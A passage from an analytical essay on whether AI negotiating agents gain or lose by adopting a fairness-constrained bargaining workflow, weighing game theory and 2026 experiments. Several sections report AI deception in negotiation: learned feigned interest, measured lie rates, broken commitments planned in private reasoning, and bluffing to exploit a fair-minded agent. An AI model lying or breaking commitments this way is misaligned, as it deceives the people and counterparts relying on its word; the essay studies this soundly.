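| One reports 3/8, the other 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
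| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent overproduce. This would reduce the firm's profit if the rival's output stayed the same, but the rival's agent responds to the extra supply by cutting back. The dishonest firm ends up with an eighth more profit than before, while the honest firm loses almost half of its profit. The dishonest owner was counting on the honest firm's agent to keep choosing the best response to what the other agent does.

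When both firms misreport as well as they can, each ends up with 28% less than if both had told the truth (last row). Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma. A negotiation tool that relies on users to report what they want could create the same temptation to misreport, and if both users did so, they could lose the gains the tool was supposed to bring them.

In another of their games, though, both owners end up better off when both misreport. In a third kind, related to the children's game of matching pennies, each owner can gain by lying alone, but once both have adjusted their lies, they get what they would have got by being honest. So whether manipulation will hurt anyone depends on the game, and we can't tell just from knowing that two agents run the same procedure.

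### Schelling's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling would have questioned this view's assumption that being bound to a known procedure is a weakness. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He also doubted that skill is always an advantage, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as obstinate as someone who really is.

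His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe a buyer who says this is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth. The buyer can show the seller the contract and wait. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

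An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling points out that a negotiator is in a firmer position when their instructions are hard or impossible to change and visible to the other side than when they are free to use judgement. A published negotiation procedure could serve this purpose very well. A clever and flexible AI agent may even gain the most from one, because everyone knows that a flexible agent could concede.

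Schelling's examples also show when a known position harms the side that holds it. He describes a government whose negotiators are free to make the best deal they can. Its partners know that it would rather concede than let the talks fail, so it may end up conceding. If the law instead limits what the negotiators can accept, and the legislature won't meet in time to change it, they can hold their ground. The partners can predict what the government will do in both cases, but they benefit only when they predict that it will give way. Likewise, when A and B divided the hat, the books and the ball, B benefited from knowing A's strategy only if A was ready to settle for the ball alone.

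This also explains the results on learning algorithms. A no-regret learner doesn't hold out for a demand of its own. It adapts to whatever the other side keeps doing, so the other side can do what the house buyer did. The firm that lied about its costs did something similar, since the lie set its agent on high output and the rival's agent adjusted.

Taken literally, the workflow's rule for choosing offers is fairly tough. When an offer leaves Bob without envy and he refuses it only in the hope of a better one, Alice keeps repeating it, as in the example with the hat lover. If Bob had read the rule, he would see that refusing again would not get him a better offer.

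However, the rule also limits Alice to divisions that might be envy-free, and Bob has no such limit if he isn't a user. A language model with the rule in its prompt can still be persuaded to accept something else. The models in the experiment didn't follow the rule exactly. Opus, for example, made a modest opening offer. An opponent might therefore reasonably expect them to concede even where the written procedure doesn't call for it.

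A tough procedure has problems too. Schelling notes that binding yourself gives up flexibility for nothing unless the other side can see and understand what you have done. The other side may also be able to undo the commitment. The seller of the house, for example, could look for the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. For software, the obvious weak point is the operator, because if a company can switch its tool off during a negotiation, the other side can hold out until it does.

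Both sides can also commit. Schelling imagines two parties bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a binding final offer before receiving the other's. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. An insistent tool might therefore be excellent for its first few users but much worse once their counterparts have it too. In the adoption game, S could be high and R low, the opposite of the pattern the first view describes.

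### Did the opponents know?

An experiment can test whether predictability hurts a user only if the opponents can predict what the user will do. Hua and colleagues don't mention telling the non-users that the other side had a workflow, or tuning them to bargain against it, and none of the settings listed with their code informs the non-users either. A non-user could still notice odd behaviour during the conversation, but it began without knowing the procedure.

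The theoretical results also assume much longer contact. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' example spends 600 rounds giving things away before it collects. A negotiation over books, hats and balls ends after a handful of offers, and the workflow starts each one with a fresh list of candidates, so there is no long record for an opponent to corrupt. (With an open tool, an opponent could make up for this by running its own copy and practising against it.)

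The mixed pairs therefore measure what adoption costs an agent against an opponent who knows nothing about the tool. That cost is P − S. If we write S′ for what the user would get against an opponent who had studied the tool, the full cost would be

P − S′ = (P − S) + (S − S′)

The last term, S − S′, is the loss from being predictable, which the experiment did not measure. Researchers could measure it by giving the same non-user the text of the workflow, letting it practise against copies of the user, and running the 44 cases again.

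The theory on known learners suggests that S − S′ would be positive. Schelling's argument suggests that it could be negative, because an opponent who knows that an offer is final has a reason to take it. It could also be negative because a language model may not be able to make good use of information about its opponent. In the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues, the seller who knew the buyer's preferences did worse than a seller who didn't.

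## Second view: the fault lies in the tool's rules

Hua and colleagues suggested skill as the reason Claude 3.5 Sonnet should refuse the workflow. But they gave a different reason for why an agent using the workflow does worse against one that isn't: the first looks for a division that is fair to both sides, while the second is under no such limit. If that fully explains the disadvantage, any agent that follows the tool's rules will do worse than an equally able opponent that doesn't, whether both are strong or both are weak.

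The results are consistent with this view. In all six mixed pairings (three models, with the tool in either seat), the agent with the tool earned less than the agent without it. Skill alone doesn't easily explain the result for Claude 3 Opus. Unaided, it failed to close half of its deals, so it was hardly an expert at winning concessions, yet Opus without the tool still outscored Opus with it.

Both explanations can be true. The fairness rule may explain why a user earns less than its opponent, and skill may explain why this matters more to Sonnet, which had less to gain from the tool.

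### A cap on what the user can ask for

Take a pool of one book, one hat and one ball. Alice, the user, values them at 6, 3 and 1. Bob, the non-user, values them at 3, 6 and 1. These are the divisions that matter:

| Alice keeps | Bob gets | Alice's score | Bob's score | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and hat | Ball | 9 | 1 | No, Bob envies Alice |
| Book and ball | Hat | 7 | 6 | Yes |
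| Book | Hat and ball | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Ball | Book and hat | 1 | 9 | No, Alice envies Bob |

If Alice knows Bob's values, the rule stops Alice from asking for more than 7, while Bob can ask for 9. In the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues, final prices tracked the first price named, so Alice's lower limit on an opening demand could lead to a worse deal even if neither agent bluffs.

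The cap tightens as Alice learns about Bob. Before Alice has learned anything, it can ask for the book and the hat, because Bob might care mostly about the ball. Ruling out a candidate can remove divisions from the permitted set but can't add any. A user with perfect information about Bob therefore demands the least, which is odd for a bargaining tool.

But the rule also protects Alice. Alice never proposes a division that leaves it with less than half of its own total, because that would make it envious. In this pool, the worst offer it can make is still worth 6 to Alice. A user that ends up with much less than half has either accepted a bad offer from Bob or stopped following the procedure.

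### What Bob gains by bluffing

The other possible cause is the way Alice learns from refusals, which Hua and colleagues concede is open to deception. How vulnerable it is depends on γ, which represents Bob's readiness to turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one.

Suppose first that γ is 0. Alice then assumes that Bob only ever refuses out of envy, which amounts to treating every refusal as honest. Alice starts with all 66 candidates for Bob's values:

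1. Alice offers Bob the ball and keeps 9 points. Bob refuses, honestly, since the ball is worth 1 to it. Alice rules out everyone who values the ball at 5 or more.
2. Alice offers Bob the hat and keeps 7 points. This is a fair offer, worth 6 to Bob, but Bob refuses anyway. Alice rules out everyone who values the hat at 5 or more, including the real Bob.
3. Alice's best remaining option is to keep only the book, for 6 points, and offer Bob the hat and the ball. Bob accepts and scores 7.

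The bluff has moved one point from Alice to Bob. Bob can't repeat the trick. After a third refusal, the only candidates left would be those who want the book itself, and Alice can't give up the book without envying Bob, so the procedure would have no offers left to make.

At γ = 1, the setting Hua and colleagues used, neither this bluff nor any other refusal of a fair offer can get Bob a better one, as long as Alice follows the rule exactly. If Bob could do better under another fair division, Alice repeats its offer, as it did with the hat lover. If the offer was already Bob's best fair division, Alice wrongly rules out the real Bob, but its later offers still leave Alice at least half of its own total. Any such division that Bob preferred would also be fair, so the original offer could not have been Bob's best fair division.

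The literal rule is too rigid to be useful here. After Bob honestly refuses the ball, Alice must still consider the possibility that he values the ball at 8 and the other items at 1 each. In that case, he would be content with the ball but might be holding out for the hat as well. The division that gives Alice 9 points therefore still has some chance of being envy-free, so she would keep proposing it forever.

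The agents in the experiment didn't behave like this. They closed their deals within a few rounds, so it is hard to blame the formula for the user's losses. The more likely cause is the tool's general aim of finding a division that both sides would consider fair. A language model can pursue that aim using its own judgement, which is open to persuasion.

For example, Bob could lie about its values. Suppose Bob says that the book is worth 2 to it and the hat and the ball 4 each. If Alice believes this, giving Bob only the hat looks unfair, because Bob would value its own share at 4 and Alice's at 6. A user of the tool cares whether Bob is envious, so it will add the ball. An ordinary selfish Alice could believe the same lie and still insist on keeping the book and the ball, because a Bob with those values would rather have the hat than nothing.

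Lies of this type are as old as the test. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that the agents Meta trained for its 2017 negotiation game learned to feign interest in items they didn't want so that they could later "concede" them, although nobody had designed them to do this.

Newer models lie in negotiations too. Zhu and colleagues estimated lie rates from their transcripts of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models stayed in the single digits or low double digits. In deals with several terms, the side that lied more tended to take a larger share. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a user that trusts its counterpart's word about what is fair would do badly against some current models.

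### The same paper's other tools

Hua and colleagues also built workflows for games in which both players can see all the payoffs. These workflows are a useful comparison because they help the same models but contain no fairness rule.

When both players move at once, the workflow has the agent look for a dominant strategy and play it if there is one. When players take turns, the workflow uses backward induction. The agent works out what a rational player would do at the last move, uses that answer to settle the move before it, and continues back to the first move.

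Without help, the models often strayed from rational play, particularly when the payoff matrix was large or the game had many successive moves. Hua and colleagues report that the workflows made the models markedly better at identifying optimal strategies. But playing the equilibrium more often doesn't always earn more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using a tool that always finds the equilibrium get 1 point each and lose whatever they had gained by cooperating.

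To see what this does to adoption, suppose that an agent without the tool cooperates half of the time. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), the average scores are:

| | Other side uses the tool | Other side doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the tool** | 1 | 3 |
| **Don't use it** | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Using the Prisoner's Dilemma tool is dominant, and a defector can't exploit the user, who never gets less than 1. But if both players adopt it, each player's payoff drops from 2.25 to 1. This is nearly the reverse of the negotiation workflow, which is good for two players who both use it but leaves a lone user behind its opponent.

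In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. Say a shared stag is worth 3 to each, a hare is worth 1, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. There is no dominant strategy, since the best choice is to copy the other hunter. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and the tool recommends the stag. That is the better equilibrium, but a user whose partner goes after a hare gets nothing. (On these payoffs, the stag is still the better bet if the partner hunts it more than a third of the time.)

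Exploitation would be an odd word for this, because the partner who chose the hare gets 1 when it could have had 3 and so has no reason to let the user down on purpose. The user's risk comes from a partner who is confused or doesn't trust the user. A partner without the tool who learned that the user had it would have a good reason to hunt the stag too.

Backward induction carries a similar risk. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a rival's market. Staying out is worth 1. If it enters, the rival can share the market, for 2 each, or start a price war, for 0 each. By backward induction, the rival will share, so the firm should enter. If the rival fights anyway, the firm gets less than it would have by staying out. The rival also does worse by fighting than by sharing, so it would fight only if it were irrational or trying to scare off later entrants.

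Hua and colleagues also let agents talk before they act. This ought to help in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter who expects its partner to believe its promise does best by keeping it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player still does better by defecting, even after promising to cooperate. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three newer models in six games with stated commitments and found that honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its commitments in all 1,000 trials of Weakest Link, where everybody depends on the person who contributes least. It broke them 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer game, where each player would prefer that somebody else volunteer. In most cases where the models broke a commitment, their private plans already described the deviation. A tool that ignores promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore giving good advice, but ignoring them in the Stag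 Hunt could keep both players from catching the stag.

One-sided adoption matters most for a comparison with the negotiation workflow, but it seems never to have been tested in these games. The code Hua and colleagues released lets the experimenter choose which player gets the workflow only in *Deal or No Deal?*. For the other games, the documented settings are the game, its type, the model and the number of rounds of talk. So the scores in the table above, and the claim that a lone user is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

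### Could the tool do without the fairness rule?

If the fairness condition makes the user lose points, one remedy is to remove it. A defender of the first view can reply that this would also remove the reason for having the tool, which is that two users always reached a deal. Without the envy-free condition, each agent would use the choosing step to propose the division it likes best, which is to keep everything. They would have no common standard to settle on, and many of their negotiations could end at 0.

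The better an agent is at closing deals without the rule, the more it would lose, so Opus would lose far more than Sonnet. Skill matters here because skilled agents get less in return for accepting the rule, not because they are worse at following it.

However, the reply assumes that the fairness rule produced the agreement, and the experiment doesn't separate the rule's effect from that of the rest of the workflow. Zhu and colleagues' results with their harness are some evidence that structured help can improve joint results without such a rule. In their job-offer scenario, pairs of business students achieved 87% of the possible joint gain on average. Several unaided models did significantly worse, including ERNIE-4.5 (81%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75%). With the harness, these two rose to 89% and 86%, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

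That scenario offers more room for mutually useful trades than the hard cases with books, hats and balls, which may have made it easier for a tool without a fairness rule to succeed there. The direct test would be to remove the envy-free condition from the workflow, change nothing else, and rerun both the pairs where two agents use the tool and the pairs where only one does. If agreement stayed near 100% and the gap between user and non-user closed, that would be very strong evidence for the second view.

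### When goodwill pays

Economists say an agent has prosocial preferences if it wants the other side to be satisfied. Several theoretical papers from 2026 deal with when such preferences make the agent better off.

The most favourable result comes from Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They model a prosocial agent as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of all agents

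where λ is 0 for a selfish agent and grows with its concern for the group. Their theorem covers "strict social dilemmas", games that meet three conditions:

- Whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, the total goes up.
- Every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
- Defecting is nevertheless dominant for every selfish agent.

In any such game, each agent earns strictly more at the best all-cooperative outcome than at any equilibrium between selfish agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both are selfish.

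An agent needs a fair amount of goodwill before it prefers to cooperate. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 + 6λ and defecting at 5 + 5λ, so λ has to be above 2. The invented payoffs for the strong negotiator (6 each for two users, 5.5 each for two non-users, and 4.5 for the user and 7 for the non-user in a mixed pair) also form a strict social dilemma if we count using the tool as cooperation, and they happen to give the same threshold. The weak negotiator needs no goodwill, because using the tool is in its own interest.

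The theorem compares a world in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone is selfish, so it offers no protection to a cooperative agent paired with a selfish one. An agent with λ = 3 cooperates even with a defector and gets 0, while the defector gets 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can make cooperation collapse, and that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can certify how cooperative they are.

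A prosocial agent should also expect to find itself in a mixed pair. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how five models played without special instructions. GPT-4o scored 4.1 or more, but Gemma 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.4 and the smaller version of GPT-5.4 all scored at or near 0. These low scorers cooperated readily when prompted to maximise the group's total, so lack of ability isn't the obstacle.

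Their experiments were designed so that the outcome with the highest total was also fair and best for each individual. In bargaining, these goals can conflict. In the earlier pool of four books, a hat and a ball, the highest total gives A 10 points and B 4, and B envies A. If B cared mainly about the total, B would hand over the hat without arguing.

Two agents can also fail to cooperate when both have goodwill. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies players who are unsure how altruistic the other one is. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who values the other's payoff at half its own will cooperate if it expects cooperation (4.5 against 4) and defect if it expects defection (3 against 2). Two such players can end up either both cooperating or both defecting. Hashidate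 shows that both outcomes are possible when the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, and that cooperation can unravel even when the players' beliefs are correct, if they aren't confident enough in them.

The model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) is the closest theoretical match to a mixed pair. People play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents and choose either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one. Each side sees which type the other has chosen. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but won't cooperate if they expect the other side to defect.

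Their illustrative payoffs are the 3, 0, 5 and 1 used above, with the extra satisfaction worth 3. If a third of the people are conditional cooperators, everybody defects when there is no moral AI, and everybody earns 1. Once moral AI is available, the formulas in the paper imply that 60% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Leaving out the extra satisfaction, the average earnings are then:

| | Earnings |
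|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperator with unrestricted AI | 1.4 |
| Selfish person with unrestricted AI | 1.8 |

The people with the moral AI earn the least, and selfish people earn the most by taking advantage of them. But the adopters earn no less than they did before, and they get the satisfaction of some mutual cooperation. So adopting the tool isn't necessarily a mistake for an agent, even if it earns less than every non-user it meets.

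The model's long-run prediction is more pessimistic. If the types that earn more become more common, selfish people gradually replace conditional cooperators. In this example, adoption reaches zero when conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population.

Adopters benefit only because the other side can see the restriction. Ao and Wu find that when opponents sometimes don't notice it, a moral AI still prevents its user from defecting but wins less cooperation in return. The mixed pairs in the 2024 experiment were an extreme case because nobody seems to have told the non-users that their opponent was looking for a fair division, so the users were restricted but got no credit for it.

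Letting people walk away can also make a good outcome possible, but it doesn't guarantee one. If people can decline a match after seeing the other side's AI, there is an equilibrium in which even selfish people choose the moral AI, because its users refuse to deal with anyone else. Everybody then earns 3. There are also other equilibria in which selfish people still come out ahead.

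## Third view: structured help protects bargainers

An agent that refuses the tool has to rely on its own judgement to bargain, and language models' judgement has weaknesses too. The third view is that these weaknesses are more dangerous than the tool's, and that a sound procedure mostly reduces them.

Hua and colleagues endorse this view in their abstract, listing "reducing susceptibility to exploitation during negotiations" among the workflow's benefits. Yet later in the paper, they conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet should refuse the workflow. The two claims are compatible only if most agents gain protection and Sonnet is an exception, or if they use "exploitation" in two different senses.

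If the third view is right, S is greater than P and R is greater than T for most agents in the adoption game. Anything that makes unaided agents bad at bargaining lowers P and T, the payoffs without the tool.

The paper offers little evidence that the workflow protects its users. When both sides used it, nearly every deal was envy-free, but neither agent was trying to take advantage of the other. By the end, the agents had ruled out about 70% of the candidates for their opponent's values. The remaining candidates included the true values in 95% of cases for Sonnet and GPT-4o, and in 80% for Claude 3 Opus. That knowledge might help against a hostile opponent, but such an opponent would also reveal less.

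### What unaided models get wrong

The better evidence comes from research on agents without a tool. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests models in auctions, markets and public goods games, where researchers can calculate the Nash equilibrium exactly and compare it with the models' behavior. The models conceded too much and often reached inefficient results even in simple games.

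Departing from equilibrium isn't always a flaw, though. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared out. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone does better if everyone contributes. A seller who concedes too much on price creates no such shared gain, because the money goes to the buyer.

Slowness is another problem. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models in supply-chain bargaining with a benchmark of rational Bayesian agents. The models closed 98.9% of their deals and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 for the benchmark. After subtracting losses from delay, the models kept 66.2% of the possible gains and the benchmark kept 96.4%. Delay hurts both sides, so it is a reason to want a better procedure, but it isn't exploitation.

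Models are also open to persuasion. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites earlier work in which tactics like pretending to be desperate improved payoffs by 20%. The system it describes uses an external decision engine, so the other side can't get the model to agree to a lower price by claiming hardship.

Even the strongest models may still have weaknesses in bargaining. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the economic results of its deals, extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also held up against hostile counterparts, while general-purpose reasoning models often collapsed. These gains came from private training rather than a shared tool, but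 they show that the unaided models had considerable room for improvement.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that feedback grounded in economic theory, given through examples in the prompt or through further training, raised deal rates for several models. A higher deal rate does not necessarily mean an agent is better protected, because an agent that accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate.

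### Bayesian agents in a trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* helps show what a formal procedure adds. In its game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, for nine turns in total, and keep whatever value they gain.

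The Bayesian agent in this study is a purpose-built program, not a language model. It updates its beliefs about the other players much as the workflow does. But it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, allowing for the chance that nobody accepts. When another player proposes a trade, it accepts any that leaves it better off.

Groups of these agents captured 74–80% of the best possible total. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% and human players 59%. The language models tended to make generous offers, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left the models themselves worse off.

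The researchers also gave the models a looser kind of help, in which the model wrote several candidate proposals and then chose among them. This made no substantial difference, so just telling a model to think harder may not protect it much.

The groups were never mixed, so the experiment provides limited evidence about exploitation. A Bayesian agent might do badly against a player who knew its acceptance rule. Suppose the agent values blue chips at 20 cents, the other player values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. Moving ten blue chips to the other player creates $7 of value. If that player offers five green chips for them, the Bayesian agent will accept because it gains 50 cents, while the other player gains $6.50.

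The Bayesian agents were already doing this to each other. Their proposals assumed, correctly, that the others would accept any gain. Each agent got three turns to propose, so the advantage could even out. An outsider who proposed in the same way but turned down small gains might do better than any of them. So the procedure that got the best results when every agent used it could still be risky for an agent that is the only one using it.

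### Seven levels of advice

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had different agents bargain over a set of items that each side valued in its own way. They varied the help in the prompt across seven levels. The first gave only the rules, and each later level kept the earlier guidance and added more. They also randomised the roles so that no agent could benefit from always having the better one.

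The agents they tested included nine variants of language models, one agent trained by reinforcement learning, and some simple fixed strategies. They analyzed a larger game, called a meta-game, in which each player's move is to choose an agent to bargain for it. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the average result for a pair of agents. An equilibrium is a mix of agents from which no player can gain by choosing a different one. An agent's regret is the equilibrium payoff minus what the agent earns against that mix.

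Here is an invented example. The numbers are the row agent's average payoffs, and the outside option is worth 2.

| | Against Tough | Against Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | 2 | 7 |
| **Flexible** | 4 | 6 |
| **Careless** | 1 | 6 |

In equilibrium, a third of the agents are Tough and the rest are Flexible, and both types earn about 5.3. Careless earns about 4.3 against this mix, so its regret is 1. Against Flexible alone, Careless does as well as Flexible, so it would have had no regret if the researchers had left Tough out.

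Regret is a narrower measure than exploitability because it tests an agent only against the equilibrium mix of agents in the study.

Each payoff in such a matrix is an average over a limited number of games, so it partly reflects luck. Smithline and colleagues accounted for this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded games, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the results each time. An equilibrium that appears in most of these samples is unlikely to result from a few odd games.

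Some of Smithline and colleagues' findings support the third view. In their workshop abstract, they conclude that adding strategic guidance step by step reduces blatant mistakes. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had almost no regret when given only the rules. Regret can't fall below zero at an exact equilibrium, so the extra advice could barely improve the model's play by this measure.

The more troubling result involves a rigid strategy that the researchers called Tough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents with detailed prompts made the plain mistake of accepting offers worth less than their outside option in about half of turns against it. The reasoning version of the same model, given only the rules, did so in about a quarter.

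The difference between a half and a quarter can't show whether the detailed prompts did harm, because the group with more guidance also lacked the other group's ability to reason at length before answering. To separate these effects, we would need to test both the ordinary model and the reasoning version with the bare rules and with the detailed prompts. If the ordinary model also accepted bad offers half of the time on bare rules, then the advice did no harm and the lack of reasoning is the more likely cause. The results do show that a detailed prompt doesn't guarantee even the most basic protection.

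### Nine engines in a freight market

Software can enforce a price limit that a prompt can only recommend. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, enforced such limits in a simulated freight market, where shippers want low prices and carriers want high ones. Each agent had a permitted price range and forfeited the negotiation if it went outside that range, although language models got two retries first. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then paired them up, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier and carriers preferring the best-paying shipper, so an agent could agree on an excellent price and still lose the deal to a rival.

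The researchers built nine negotiation engines, from simple concession rules to trained neural networks. Two of them matter most here:

- OPT2 draws a trend line through the opponent's past offers to predict what it will accept, then calculates the price with the best expected result.
- ML2 learned to imitate OPT2's offers, and learned separately when to accept.

OPT2 picks at random from a range of offers whose expected value is within 5% of the best. This is meant to stop an opponent who watches many negotiations from working out exactly what it will do next.

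Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters then entered smaller versions of the market. Each worked on the same side as OPT2, ML2 and R (the simplest rule-based engine) and faced the same counterparts. Over 40 simulated days in each role, the models earned significantly less than OPT2 or ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons. The other four were inconclusive.

"Losing" here doesn't mean that OPT2 beat a model across the table. It means that OPT2 earned more in the same role, in the same market, on the same day. This is actually closer to what an adopter needs to know than a comparison between the two sides of a deal, because it shows what a different procedure would have earned in a similar position. (It isn't the same as giving the model a tool, since the engine replaced the model altogether.)

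Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would have scored higher as carriers by never making a deal. Both got a match every day, but they averaged $113 and $136 below the market's reference price, while a carrier with no match scored zero. This was partly because the limits the researchers set allowed prices below the reference.

But R, which follows fixed rules and can't be persuaded, also lost money as a carrier, about $61 per day. Against R, the language models had 10 significant losses, 4 wins and 4 inconclusive results. Two of those wins came from models that beat R largely because they mostly failed to get a match. Evidently having a procedure is not enough, and OPT2 did well because its procedure was good.

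There are other reasons for caution. All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and they declare this as a potential competing interest. None of the models was close to the frontier in November 2026, and each had a single fixed prompt. The largest DeepSeek model almost never got a match because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics card. At least two of the 32 losses were therefore due to slow hardware rather than bad bargaining.

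Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the language models, averaged a profit of $1,264 per day, the highest of any shipper in its part of the study. OPT2 averaged $1,149 and ML2 averaged $1,118, but the differences were not statistically significant. Still, there is no sign that handing over to an engine would have helped this model as a shipper.

The tournament among the engines also shows how a tool can fail when conditions change. One engine, RL, was trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, where its reward depended only on the price it got for a deal. Its training included no shippers who agreed to a price and then chose a cheaper carrier. As a carrier, RL found a match 62% of the time in a balanced market and 84% of the time when carriers were scarce, but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce.

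No one deliberately exploited RL. It still finished fifth of the nine carriers by average earnings in that market, because the few deals it won were very profitable. But it would have won too few deals for a firm that needed full trucks, and testing one negotiation at a time would not have revealed this.

A second engine, RL2, trained against rivals and kept its match rate above 90% as a carrier. But as a shipper, it opened at roughly 94% of the highest price it was allowed to pay, and its counterparts accepted at once, so an opponent could profit from RL2 without knowing anything about it. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace the high opening offers to RL2's training, in which a signal about the state of its other negotiations never varied.

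### When people choose whether to delegate

Human adopters add a complication, because they can overrule the tool. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play the chip-trading game in groups of three. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help from the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change.
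- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate chose the move and made it, with no veto.

Players decided at every turn whether to use the help. Groups without AI had captured 53.7% of the possible gains in an earlier study. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, while the advisor and the coach made little difference. The improvement with the delegate was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

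Still, 44% of people preferred the advisor, while 19% preferred the delegate. They sent the advisor's offers unchanged only about 70% of the time, and the researchers think the edits removed some of the best trades. If so, help that leaves people in control may protect them less, because they can override it when it would help most.

The individual scores show a pattern similar to that of the mixed pairs of 2024. Players without AI in the earlier study averaged 0.179 of the whole group's possible gains. In the delegate games, people who used the delegate for at least one proposal averaged 0.201, and people who never used it averaged 0.218. Users seem to have done better than they would have without the tool, and non-users better still, though none of these differences is statistically reliable.

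One explanation is that the delegate proposed bigger trades, which were especially good for the people receiving the offers. The person proposing gained slightly less per trade than usual. Anyone who declined to use the delegate could still benefit from the offers that other people's delegates made.

But people chose whether to use it, so the non-users may have been better players. Some evidence supports this. Players who found the game harder tended to score lower, and those who wanted no AI help reported less mental effort than the rest. However, non-users did not stand out in the other games, where they averaged 0.162 when the advisor was available and 0.191 when the coach was. If good players generally refused help, non-users should have scored well there too.

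If the pattern is real, the first and third views are both partly right, because the tool protects the people who adopt it, but people still do better by refusing it as long as enough others adopt it.

### Why the best agent might still refuse

A defender of the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence, because a tool can outperform unaided models on average and still be a poor choice for the best of them. Suppose a tool raises the payoffs of nine models from 4 to 5 and lowers that of a tenth from 6 to 5.5. The average rises from 4.2 to 5.05, but the tenth model should still refuse the tool. We can therefore infer little about Sonnet from the large gains that GPT-4o and Opus made when both sides used the workflow.

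As in PieArena, the strongest agents in these studies seem to have had the least to gain. o3-mini had almost no regret to remove, and Llama 3.3 70B earned at least as much as the engines as a shipper. However, these results show only that help did little for strong agents, not that it harmed them, as the first view requires.

They also depend on who the opponents were. o3-mini was safe against the other agents in its study, but the small model trained to negotiate shows that a specialist can extract more than general-purpose models do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, that more capable agents extract more from weaker ones across more than 30 models. An agent that needs no protection against today's opponents may need it against stronger ones.

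## What the payoff figures show

Hua and colleagues compared the payoffs in a small matrix and concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet should refuse the workflow. Two of the matrix's eight numbers are misprints, and one of the misprints changes the equilibrium.

The paper also has a separate table of results for each condition, with scores, agreement rates and totals that can be used to check the matrix. The corrections, averages and standard errors below are calculated from those tables and don't appear in the paper.

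### Two swapped digits

When only Bob used the workflow, the results table for Sonnet gives Alice 6.39 points, Bob 5.70 and the pair 12.09. The payoff matrix gives Bob 5.07 for the same condition. Since 6.39 and 5.70 add up to 12.09, and 5.07 would bring the total to only 11.46, somebody evidently swapped two digits when copying the number. Here is Sonnet's matrix with the figures from the results tables, Alice's payoff first:

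| | Bob uses the tool | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses the tool** | 5.93, 6.16 | 4.88, 6.57 |
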